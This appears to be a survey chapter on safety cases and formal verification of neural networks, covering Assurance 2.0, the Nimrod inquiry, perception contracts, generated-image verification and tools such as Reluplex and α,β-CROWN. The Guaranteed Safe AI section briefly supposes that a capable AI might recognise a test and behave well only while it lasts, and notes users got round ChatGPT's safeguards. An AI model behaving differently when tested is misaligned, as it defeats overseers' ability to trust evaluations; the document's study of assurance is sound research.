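Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, sets stricter rules for the argument. It permits only five types of argument step, and in each step the smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one. Any condition this depends on must be stated as a claim. In the example, dividing safety into two hazards would require the claim that no other serious hazard exists. Reviewers can challenge any part of the case with a "defeater", a statement of doubt such as "the model leaves out friction" or "the radar may follow the wrong vehicle". The team has to refute every defeater or accept it as a remaining risk before the case is complete.

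Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite. For example, a car that fails in one of every 10,000 simulated runs has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without failure. Completing 1,000 runs without failure therefore barely distinguishes it from a car that never fails, though it all but rules out a car that fails once in 100 runs. For the argument as a whole, Bloomfield and Rushby require that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the verdict. This standard is demanding, but whether it is met depends on who is trying to think of such information.

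### What has gone wrong with safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined three real safety arguments, two for air traffic management and one for a nuclear waste store. They found fallacies in all three, including reasons that did not support the conclusion. Three cases cannot show how common such errors are, but these were serious documents about major risks, and the errors remained in the published versions.

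The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The safety case, which the contractor and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a few years earlier, should have caught this danger, but the people who prepared it tended to assume that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. When the contractor handed over its work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Haddon-Cave also criticised GSN, because a diagram that starts from "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can lead people to the conclusion they have already assumed, and because some consultants had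 produced charts yards long that no longer helped anybody to think.

Leveson (2011) argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence favourably. To counter this confirmation bias, she wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She adds that nobody has carefully evaluated whether safety cases work. The Nimrod disaster fits her account well, but it cannot show on its own that engineers would have done better without a safety case.

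In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?*, Graydon (2015) surveyed proposals to write safety arguments in formal logic. He found it unclear whether this improves the arguments or justifies the cost, and warned that it could exclude reviewers who cannot read logic. Those reviewers might include, for example, a brake engineer who knows why a claim is false.

Some researchers have tried to calculate a confidence score for the whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found that proponents usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment. Graydon and Holloway also constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers. This could happen, for instance, if a method averaged confidence over 20 hazards.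 It would give 95 per cent to a system that fully controlled 19 of them and did nothing about the twentieth.

### Replies, and safety cases for AI

The defenders concede much of this, and Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance. Defeaters are one answer, and another is a counter-case, in which someone argues for the opposite claim. Under their approach, a team can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, which is close to what Leveson wants. To combine confidence, they suggest adding up the doubts as a worst case instead of averaging them. With a 1 per cent doubt about each of 20 hazards, confidence in the whole could then be as low as 80 per cent. This avoids overconfidence, but in a large case the result soon becomes too pessimistic to help anyone decide.

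Feakins and colleagues criticise how people use safety cases. They argue that a proper case grows out of risk management from the start of development until the system retires. They call a case written at the end to approve a finished product "paper safety". They make this criticism of recent safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which mostly justify a decision to deploy. They observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft did not crash. One template they criticise links evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

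The AI researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defence of safety cases as engineers ought to write them, but the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be a proper one, and it came from an industry with long experience of them.

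The method itself is also harder to apply to general-purpose AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the classical approach relies on a precise specification and on hazards that engineers can identify with fault trees or FMEA. Developers of large models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore propose reusable patterns for such situations, including one for arguing that an AI system is no riskier than the process it replaces. A small car-following network with fixed weights and a single task avoids most of these difficulties, so the classical approach suits it much better than it suits a chatbot.

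Software can take over some of the search for flaws. In 2023, Chen and colleagues' tool Trusta translated claims into logical formulas and used automatic solvers to check whether the smaller claims implied the larger one. If a safety case claims safety at 25 to 30 metres per second but its evidence covers only 25 to 26 and 27 to 30, a solver would find the gap. In several industrial case studies, Trusta found subtle problems that manual inspection typically misses, which partly answers Graydon's doubts. It also used the language models of the time to draft safety cases, which were 50 to 80 per cent similar to human ones. Similarity is a poor measure of quality here, because a draft could closely resemble a human case and have the same omissions.

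More recent proposals would automate more of the work. Lee and colleagues describe a "validator" that regulators could use to check a case for completeness and consistency, and a "builder" that updates the case after each round of design or testing. These tools can compare a safety case with its own hazard list, but a hazard missing from both is much harder to catch. If a proof left out friction and no claim in the case mentioned it, a solver would not flag the omission. A language model might, since it can draw on knowledge outside the document, but somebody must still judge whether each problem it flags is real.

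### Between tests and proof

Hazard analysis can reveal dangers that testing misses because the test scenarios leave them out. The simulated braking scenario has no car behind the braking car, so no number of runs would show that needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. An analyst who asks when braking could do harm would quickly find this danger, and the testers could then add a third car. The safety case also helps find gaps in testing, since it shows which claim each test supports and which claims have no evidence yet.

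A proof covers every case in its model, and another person can rerun it and get the same answer. Semi-formal analysis guarantees neither, so two competent teams can produce different hazard lists for the same car, and neither team can check its list against a complete one. Sometimes engineers can make up for this by removing the means of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not hold enough fissile material. That argument does not depend on listing everything that might go wrong in the control room. Engineers cannot do the same for a car on a motorway, because it needs the speed that makes it dangerous.

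Proof-based approaches to AI can neglect hazard analysis. "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a proposal to combine a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier that checks one against the other. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome it as an exception to the weak assurance they see elsewhere, but find that it covers only three of their eight steps. The missing steps include hazard analysis, checking that the safety requirements cover the hazards, and making the overall case, which they consider the three most important and failure-prone steps of all.

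## Which functions can be given a requirement precise enough to prove

Once engineers have listed the hazards, they must turn each one into a requirement. The second premise of the safety argument is that meeting this requirement prevents the hazard. For a proof, the requirement has to be a mathematical statement about quantities in the model, such as distances, speeds or pixel values. Engineers can write this statement in one line for some functions, but nobody knows how to write it for others. Without it, formal analysis cannot start, regardless of network size or computing power.

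### From a distance limit to a pedestrian

A limit on one measured quantity is the easiest requirement to state precisely. "The gap never falls below 10 metres" and "the battery never gets hotter than 60°C" both compare a quantity already in the model with a fixed number. Engineers may choose a poor limit, but its meaning and its link to the hazard are clear.

Writing a rule for avoiding collisions between aircraft takes expert work. Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height and should pass at least 32 metres apart vertically (the figures are invented). If one can climb at 8 metres per second, the climb takes 4 seconds. If its pilot needs 5 seconds to react, the warning must come at least 9 seconds before the aircraft would meet. But if the other aircraft starts to climb at the same time and rate, the two stay at the same height. Before writing the rule, experts have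 to decide what the other pilot might do, how slowly their own pilot might react, and how many needless warnings crews will tolerate.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, describe how Genin and colleagues checked a learned controller for vertical collision avoidance. The researchers worked out a cautious range of safe commands for each critical situation. They then divided the situations into small boxes, and an automatic solver checked whether the controller's command stayed within the safe range throughout each box. The solver could do this only because the researchers had supplied the ranges.

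Experts can sometimes state only part of what they want a network to do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition for verification tools that includes networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how long a mechanical part will last. One type of requirement is monotonicity, for example that signs of greater wear must never lengthen the prediction. This is precise and sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the predictions are accurate, because a network that predicted 1,000 hours for every part would satisfy it.

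"Detect every pedestrian" is much harder to specify. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls a formal specification for such perception tasks "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A camera image is a grid of numbers, so the requirement would have to state which grids show a pedestrian. A child half hidden by a parked car and an adult in a wheelchair share no simple pattern of pixel values. Engineers could not list the images either, since even a grey picture of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^308 possible versions. If they had a formula that picked out the pedestrians, they could use it in the car instead of the network.

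### Local robustness

Researchers therefore often prove something weaker. They take one image, x₀, and allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if its answer stays the same for every image x within those limits:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then answer(x) = answer(x₀)

A common choice for ε is 1/255 of the full range, or one step of brightness. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are more than 10^1,400 possible images. No test could try them all, but tools can prove the property for some networks, using methods the next section explains.

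This definition is weak because it compares the network's answers only with each other, not with the correct answer. A network that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would be perfectly robust. If a network misses a pedestrian in one photograph, a proof of robustness for that photograph guarantees that it also misses the pedestrian in every nearly identical one. In one of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, tools try to prove the robustness of two image classifiers that get only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images right. That is fair in a contest between tools, but it shows how much robustness can differ from correctness.

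Researchers can remove part of the problem by using only images that the network classifies correctly. The proof then covers a tiny neighbourhood around each of those images, and almost every new image from a moving car will fall outside all of them. A passing shadow, for example, changes many pixels by far more than one step. A much larger ε would not help, because it would eventually permit changes big enough to erase the pedestrian, and then the answer should change. Local robustness rules out slight noise or tampering flipping a correct answer, but it does not prevent the car from hitting someone.

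### Requirements for the whole car

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way round this. They argued that engineers may not need to specify the perception component at all, and should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. A car could have to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement contains no pixels, and its link to the hazard is as clear as in the car-following example. Rueß and Burton write a similar one for emergency braking:

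EB(S) ⊆ S

Here S is a set of safe states, and the formula means that emergency braking, started anywhere in S, keeps the car in S.

This supports the second premise but weakens the third. The car's behavior depends on what its camera records, so the analysis has to include every image the camera could produce in each state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that no interpretable equation turns a physical state into a pixel image. Seshia and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, writing that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. A model that allowed for anything would produce so many false alarms that the analysis would be useless.

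The VERIFAI toolkit keeps the requirement for the whole system and searches for violations in a simulator, which is still a form of testing. To get a proof, researchers have to replace the camera with something they can analyze mathematically, and they have tried two main substitutes.

### Contracts that bound the camera's error

One substitute is a limit on how wrong the perception system can be. Suppose that the car's estimate of the gap is always within 5 metres of the truth. A controller that keeps the estimated gap above 57 metres then keeps the real gap above 52, and the proof needs no images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call such a limit a perception contract. It has to meet two conditions:

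- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the perception system's output stays within the limit.
- Correctness: the whole system meets its requirement whenever the output stays within the limit.

A wide limit makes conformance easy but correctness hard, because the controller has to cope with larger errors. Engineers can prove correctness with the usual methods for closed loops, but they cannot prove conformance and have to measure it by sampling.

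Li and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and has to stay within a series of shrinking boxes on the way down. Their algorithm varied the daylight's brightness and the sun's angle, and removed lighting conditions until it could prove correctness for the rest. Surprisingly, one removed region had close to normal daylight, but glare from the sun hid the runway markings from the perception system. The algorithm had found real dangers, since eight of ten simulated landings under removed conditions broke the requirement.

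The guarantee for the remaining conditions is weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes that the perception system always stays within the contract, and it did so in only 92.4 per cent of 40,000 samples. Li and colleagues also simulated 30 landings under these conditions. About 410 of the 30,000 observations fell outside the contract, or roughly 14 per landing. All 30 landings met the requirement, although one left the set of states that the analysis had calculated. The simulations suggest that occasional large errors do little harm here, but the proof does not establish this.

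Engineers can also use a contract in reverse while the system runs. Software works out which true states could have produced the camera's estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If the estimate in fog is 60 metres and the true gap could be anything from 45 to 70, the car behaves as if it were 45. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied this to simulated cruise control with cameras. The correction kept the system safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original had become unsafe, and added an average of only 2.8 per cent to the time taken. They attribute the other 12 failures to violations of conformance. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a similar method to land a real quadcopter safely, a task that failed without it. However, the limits on the true state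 come from data and hold only with high probability.

### An aircraft on a generated runway

The other substitute is a network that draws the camera's images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used one to analyse a system that steers a small aircraft, a Cessna 208B, along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing supplies the view, which comes from a flight simulator, and software shrinks it to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

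φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 metres from the runway's centre line and pointing parallel to it would steer 3.7 degrees back towards the line. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft moves towards the centre line and never goes past the runway's side edges, which are 10 metres from the line.

Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch, because describing the camera's images directly would have meant defining every pattern of pixels that looks like a runway. In such a network, a generator draws images and a second network learns to tell them from the training images, so the generator has to improve. The generator receives p and θ, plus two extra numbers that represent differences between images at the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The researchers then trained a simpler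 network to imitate the generator, because verification tools could not handle the generator itself.

Joining this network to the controller produced a combined system with four inputs instead of 128 and a steering angle as its output.

1. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
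3. The equations of motion gave every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. By following these steps from cell to cell, they found the starting cells from which no path leaves the runway.

If its heading is reasonably straight, the aircraft provably stays on the runway from any position across the runway's width. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

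The result is an exact statement about distances, proved for a controller whose only input is pixels. But it covers only images the generator can produce. To check how well these match the simulator's images, Katz and colleagues found the closest generated image to each training image. Most were very close, and the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. This check cannot detect what is missing from the training images, which showed one part of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, and the proof does not cover a wet surface or a parked lorry.

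Katz and colleagues also had to decide which generated images counted as realistic. Their first results included odd-looking images when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This hardly affected the match with the training images, and leaving out impossible images is reasonable. But the cut still relied on a judgement about what a runway looks like, and nobody can write that judgement down as a requirement. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is still no established method for modelling the range of real images a system might meet.

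### Where researchers have applied formal methods

In a wider review, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for research from 2020 to June 2025. From 916 papers, they selected 46 studies that applied formal methods to machine learning and reported experiments. The table groups the review's categories.

| Subject of the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Neural network controllers | 11 |
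| Policies learned by trial and error, for one agent or several | 7 |
| Perception, including labelling each pixel of an image | 7 |
| Networks that use low-precision numbers | 4 |
| Networks for sequences, such as sensor readings over time | 4 |
| Chatbots | 1 |
| Other | 12 |

Of the 46 studies, 18 cover controllers or learned policies. This fits the pattern above, since their requirements usually concern physical quantities. Several of the image studies proved robustness rather than correct recognition.

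Newcomb and Ochoa found that the studies concentrate on small or medium-sized networks. Many evaluations used only small benchmarks from one field, without real-world validation. Only seven studies explicitly discussed their limitations and threats to their validity, and another six did so in part. The search terms included "testing" and "safety-critical", so the 46 studies are only a sample of the field. Even so, they provide little evidence that engineers are using such proofs outside research.

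The chatbot study also shows how a requirement narrows when the task is open-ended. Its monitor checked whether a conversation followed a set protocol, but not whether the answers were true or harmless. The monitor relied on the chatbot software to turn each message into structured data first. Newcomb and Ochoa list the verification of large language models, which provide no such data, as a gap in the research.

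### Extending proof to general-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to close that gap with a specification, a world model and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby found this proposal incomplete. The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computation increases. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Ideally, society would decide through collective deliberation how much risk the specification allows.

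Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing cannot justify high confidence in a very capable system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but engineers can specify that a bridge must carry a known load without falling down as easily as they can specify a distance limit.

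For general-purpose AI, the requirement might be that the system never causes harm to a person, though Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. For example, supporters of such proofs would like a machine that makes DNA to order to refuse any sequence without a proof of safety, but the proof would have to predict what the sequence does inside a living body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software tools, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

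In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using many specifications at once so that an error in one matters less. Other supporters accept that the scarcity of such proofs today is evidence of difficulty, but expect AI to make much better mathematics available, at a time when attackers are also becoming more capable. This second reply is stronger for verification than for specification, because a better prover can find proofs that people would have missed but cannot determine which properties they should have asked it to prove.

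A cautious specification can avoid the need to predict harm. The DNA machine could be restricted to sequences on an approved list, and engineers could prove that its software follows this rule. The proof would depend on the list, and researchers would need a separate review to make anything new. That restriction may be worthwhile for a narrow machine, but it removes much of the benefit of an AI whose value lies in doing unforeseen tasks.

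Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) raise a logical objection in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A puzzle from the theory of computing shows how such conflicts arise. A program could ask the AI whether the program will ever stop, do the opposite of whatever the AI answers, and stop if it gets no answer. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI has to stay silent. A person who trusts the AI to be safe can work this out and know that the program will stop, and so solves a problem that the AI cannot. The proof rules out a perfect system under these strict definitions, but it does not prevent a proof that an AI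 keeps to a narrower requirement, such as the approved list.

The results so far are for narrow systems. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes, on a small scale, all three parts of the proposal by Dalrymple, Barrett and others. The specification requires a car to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The world model combines equations of motion with a network that generates 32-by-32-pixel camera images. The verifier covers starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells.

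The method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), used with an older greyscale image generator, had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. No controller could have prevented most of these failures, because stopping in time is impossible from just under a third of the starting states, even at the model's full braking of 7.9 metres per second squared.

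However, the older generator produces poor images, with about the right brightness but without the structure of the scene. Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a better one for colour images. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can state which conditions a proof covers. With this generator they have decided just over 80 per cent of the cells, using a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's. They trained the generator on simulated images and state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". The specification, stopping before an obstacle, is also among the easiest to write, so even a complete result would not show that anyone can specify harm.

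## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

The third premise of the safety argument is that analysis shows the modelled system meets its requirement. The easiest part of the system to analyse is the network by itself, without the car or aircraft. The requirement is then simply that the output must stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. For the car-following network, the requirement might be that it brakes whenever the gap is under 30 metres and shrinking by more than 5 metres per second. Infinitely many inputs meet these conditions, so a proof has to cover whole ranges of them at once.

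### A network with two neurons

Each neuron in the car-following network passes on its sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Engineers call this rule ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", and write it as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with only two such neurons is enough to show how the proofs work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Nobody can check a network of 100 neurons by inspection, so a verification tool has to calculate step by step from the inputs to the output.

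The method that needs the least computation uses interval bounds, the smallest and largest values that each quantity could have. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum y is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. It doesn't show a violation either, because the range from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second, and interval bounds don't record that both neurons receive the same x.

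Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is again between 0 and 1. The network therefore meets the requirement over the whole range.

The method is sound because the calculated range always contains the true outputs. For example, a tool could never "prove" the false requirement y ≤ 0.9, because however finely it split the input range, one piece would still contain x = 1, where y is 1. Without splitting, the method is incomplete because it could not decide a requirement that was true.

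Most tools automate the splitting with a procedure called branch-and-bound:

1. Try some inputs from the range. If one breaks the requirement, report it and stop.
2. Calculate bounds on the output. If they meet the requirement, this range is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the range in two and repeat the steps on each part.

The requirement holds once it has been proved for every part. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each once would give 2^3,072 parts. Tools can instead split on a neuron, with one branch assuming that its sum is positive and the other that it is negative. In the two-neuron network, this gives the same split at x = 0.

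Better bounds reduce the need to split. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points. This gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

and adding the two gives y ≤ 1. The x cancels out because these bounds, unlike intervals, keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. The requirement is proved without any splitting. Such linear bounds take more work per neuron than intervals do, and in a deep network they still leave some slack at every undecided neuron, so hard problems still need branch-and-bound.

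### Exact answers and their cost

Engineers can also give the problem to a solver that searches directly for a violation, here an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1.5. Apart from the ReLUs, a network is a set of linear equations, which the standard technique of linear programming solves efficiently. But each ReLU neuron can be either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero, so two neurons produce four cases.

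| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that fit | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 |

No case allows y to exceed 1.5, so the requirement holds. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logic with arithmetic, work through such cases by making a choice, following its consequences and backing up when they contradict each other. Integer programming turns the choice into a number d that must be 0 or 1. If a is the first neuron's output, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

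a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ d, a ≤ x + 1 − d

The constraints force a to equal x when d is 1 and 0 when d is 0. If the solver temporarily allows d to be a fraction, the largest possible a is (x + 1)/2, which is the straight-line bound again.

Both approaches are complete in principle, but n undecided neurons can produce 2^n cases to check. A neuron is undecided if its sum could be positive for some inputs in the range and negative for others. With 300 such neurons, there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited reach of general-purpose solvers to this growth.

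A cleverer solver can skip most of the cases most of the time, but probably not always, because the problem is NP-complete. This means two things. If someone proposes a violating input, anyone can check it quickly by running the network once. And the problem is at least as hard as any other whose solutions are quick to check, including the classic puzzle of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logic formula. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved the second part by turning formulas into networks. (Guy Katz led this work, and Sydney Katz led the runway study.)

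Take the clause "p or q or not r", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If at least one part of the clause is true, the inner sum is at least 1, so the ReLU gives 0 and c is 1. Otherwise c is 0. The network computes c for every clause and adds up the results, so for a formula with 50 clauses, the total reaches 50 only if the inputs satisfy all of them. Extra neurons can rule out fractional inputs, because for x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. A tool that could always quickly determine whether the total can reach 50 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

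NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the tools in the 2025 competition solved all 100, while three others solved 59, 44 and 18. All six tools ran on the same networks, so performance depends a lot on how well a tool chooses what to split.

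### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and delays deciding whether a neuron is on or off for as long as it can. Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on the same two-neuron network, looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5.

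1. The algorithm starts with every quantity at 0. The output is too low, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU rule, so it raises the input to 0.5.
4. The neuron's input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0.

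All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is the answer, and the algorithm found it without considering separate cases. On larger networks, it splits on a neuron only after several attempts to repair it have failed. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled the rest.

Reluplex was tested on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. 45 neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system chooses the one with the lowest score. The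 options are "clear of conflict" (the aircraft can hold its course) and a weak or strong turn to either side, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second respectively. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network the system uses.

Developers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a faulty answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements covering whole regions of inputs. The table shows five of them.

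| Requirement | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 11 minutes per network on average |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 2.7 hours per proof on average |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked | 5.4 hours |
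| If the height difference is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violation found | 11 hours |
| If the height difference is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer | Ran out of time |

The longest successful proof for a single network took 50 hours. The best of the general-purpose solvers tested solved three of eight much simpler problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

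The violation in the table was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table's, simulations had already hinted at the problem, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. Another violation turned out to be a fault in the requirement, which was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score for a distant, slower aircraft. 35 networks violated it, but the developers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. A proof tool can find where a network violates a requirement, but people have to decide which of the two to change.

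The size of the input range affects proof time as much as the size of the network does. A wider range takes longer because it leaves more neurons undecided. Katz and colleagues checked the local robustness of the advice around one of their test points. Proving it for input changes of up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, while proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

These networks are now an easy test. The competition splits all ten requirements into 186 checks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2025, three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. These included the requirement on strong turns for which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the improvement comes from faster computers, since the competition machines have up to 64 processor cores or a graphics processor (GPU). But even a thousandfold increase in speed would help little against 2^300 cases,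 so the better bounds and splitting rules probably matter more. The car-following network, with five inputs and 100 neurons, is smaller than any of the networks in this test.

### How far the tools reach

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the time limits for one set of problems may add up to about six hours. A correct proof or violation scores 10 points, running out of time scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that breaks the requirement.

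Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 sets of problems in its main track and nine more in a second track. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won by solving 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 per cent. It proved the property in 1,493 of these and found a violation in the other 1,082. The tool uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound on a GPU.

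α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems in one set of tiny sentence classifiers, which inflates the 95 per cent figure. The results for individual sets, given here for α,β-CROWN in 2025, are more informative. Sizes are the number of stored weights and other constants in each network.

| Task of the network | Size | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
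| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Classifying small images, with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 129 |
| Classifying larger images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 |
| Classifying full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The largest network, VGG-16, was among the easiest to verify, and the two transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, were the hardest. VGG-16's requirements range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and changing one pixel leaves most neurons fixed as either active or inactive. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The two tested were cut-down versions with two or three layers.

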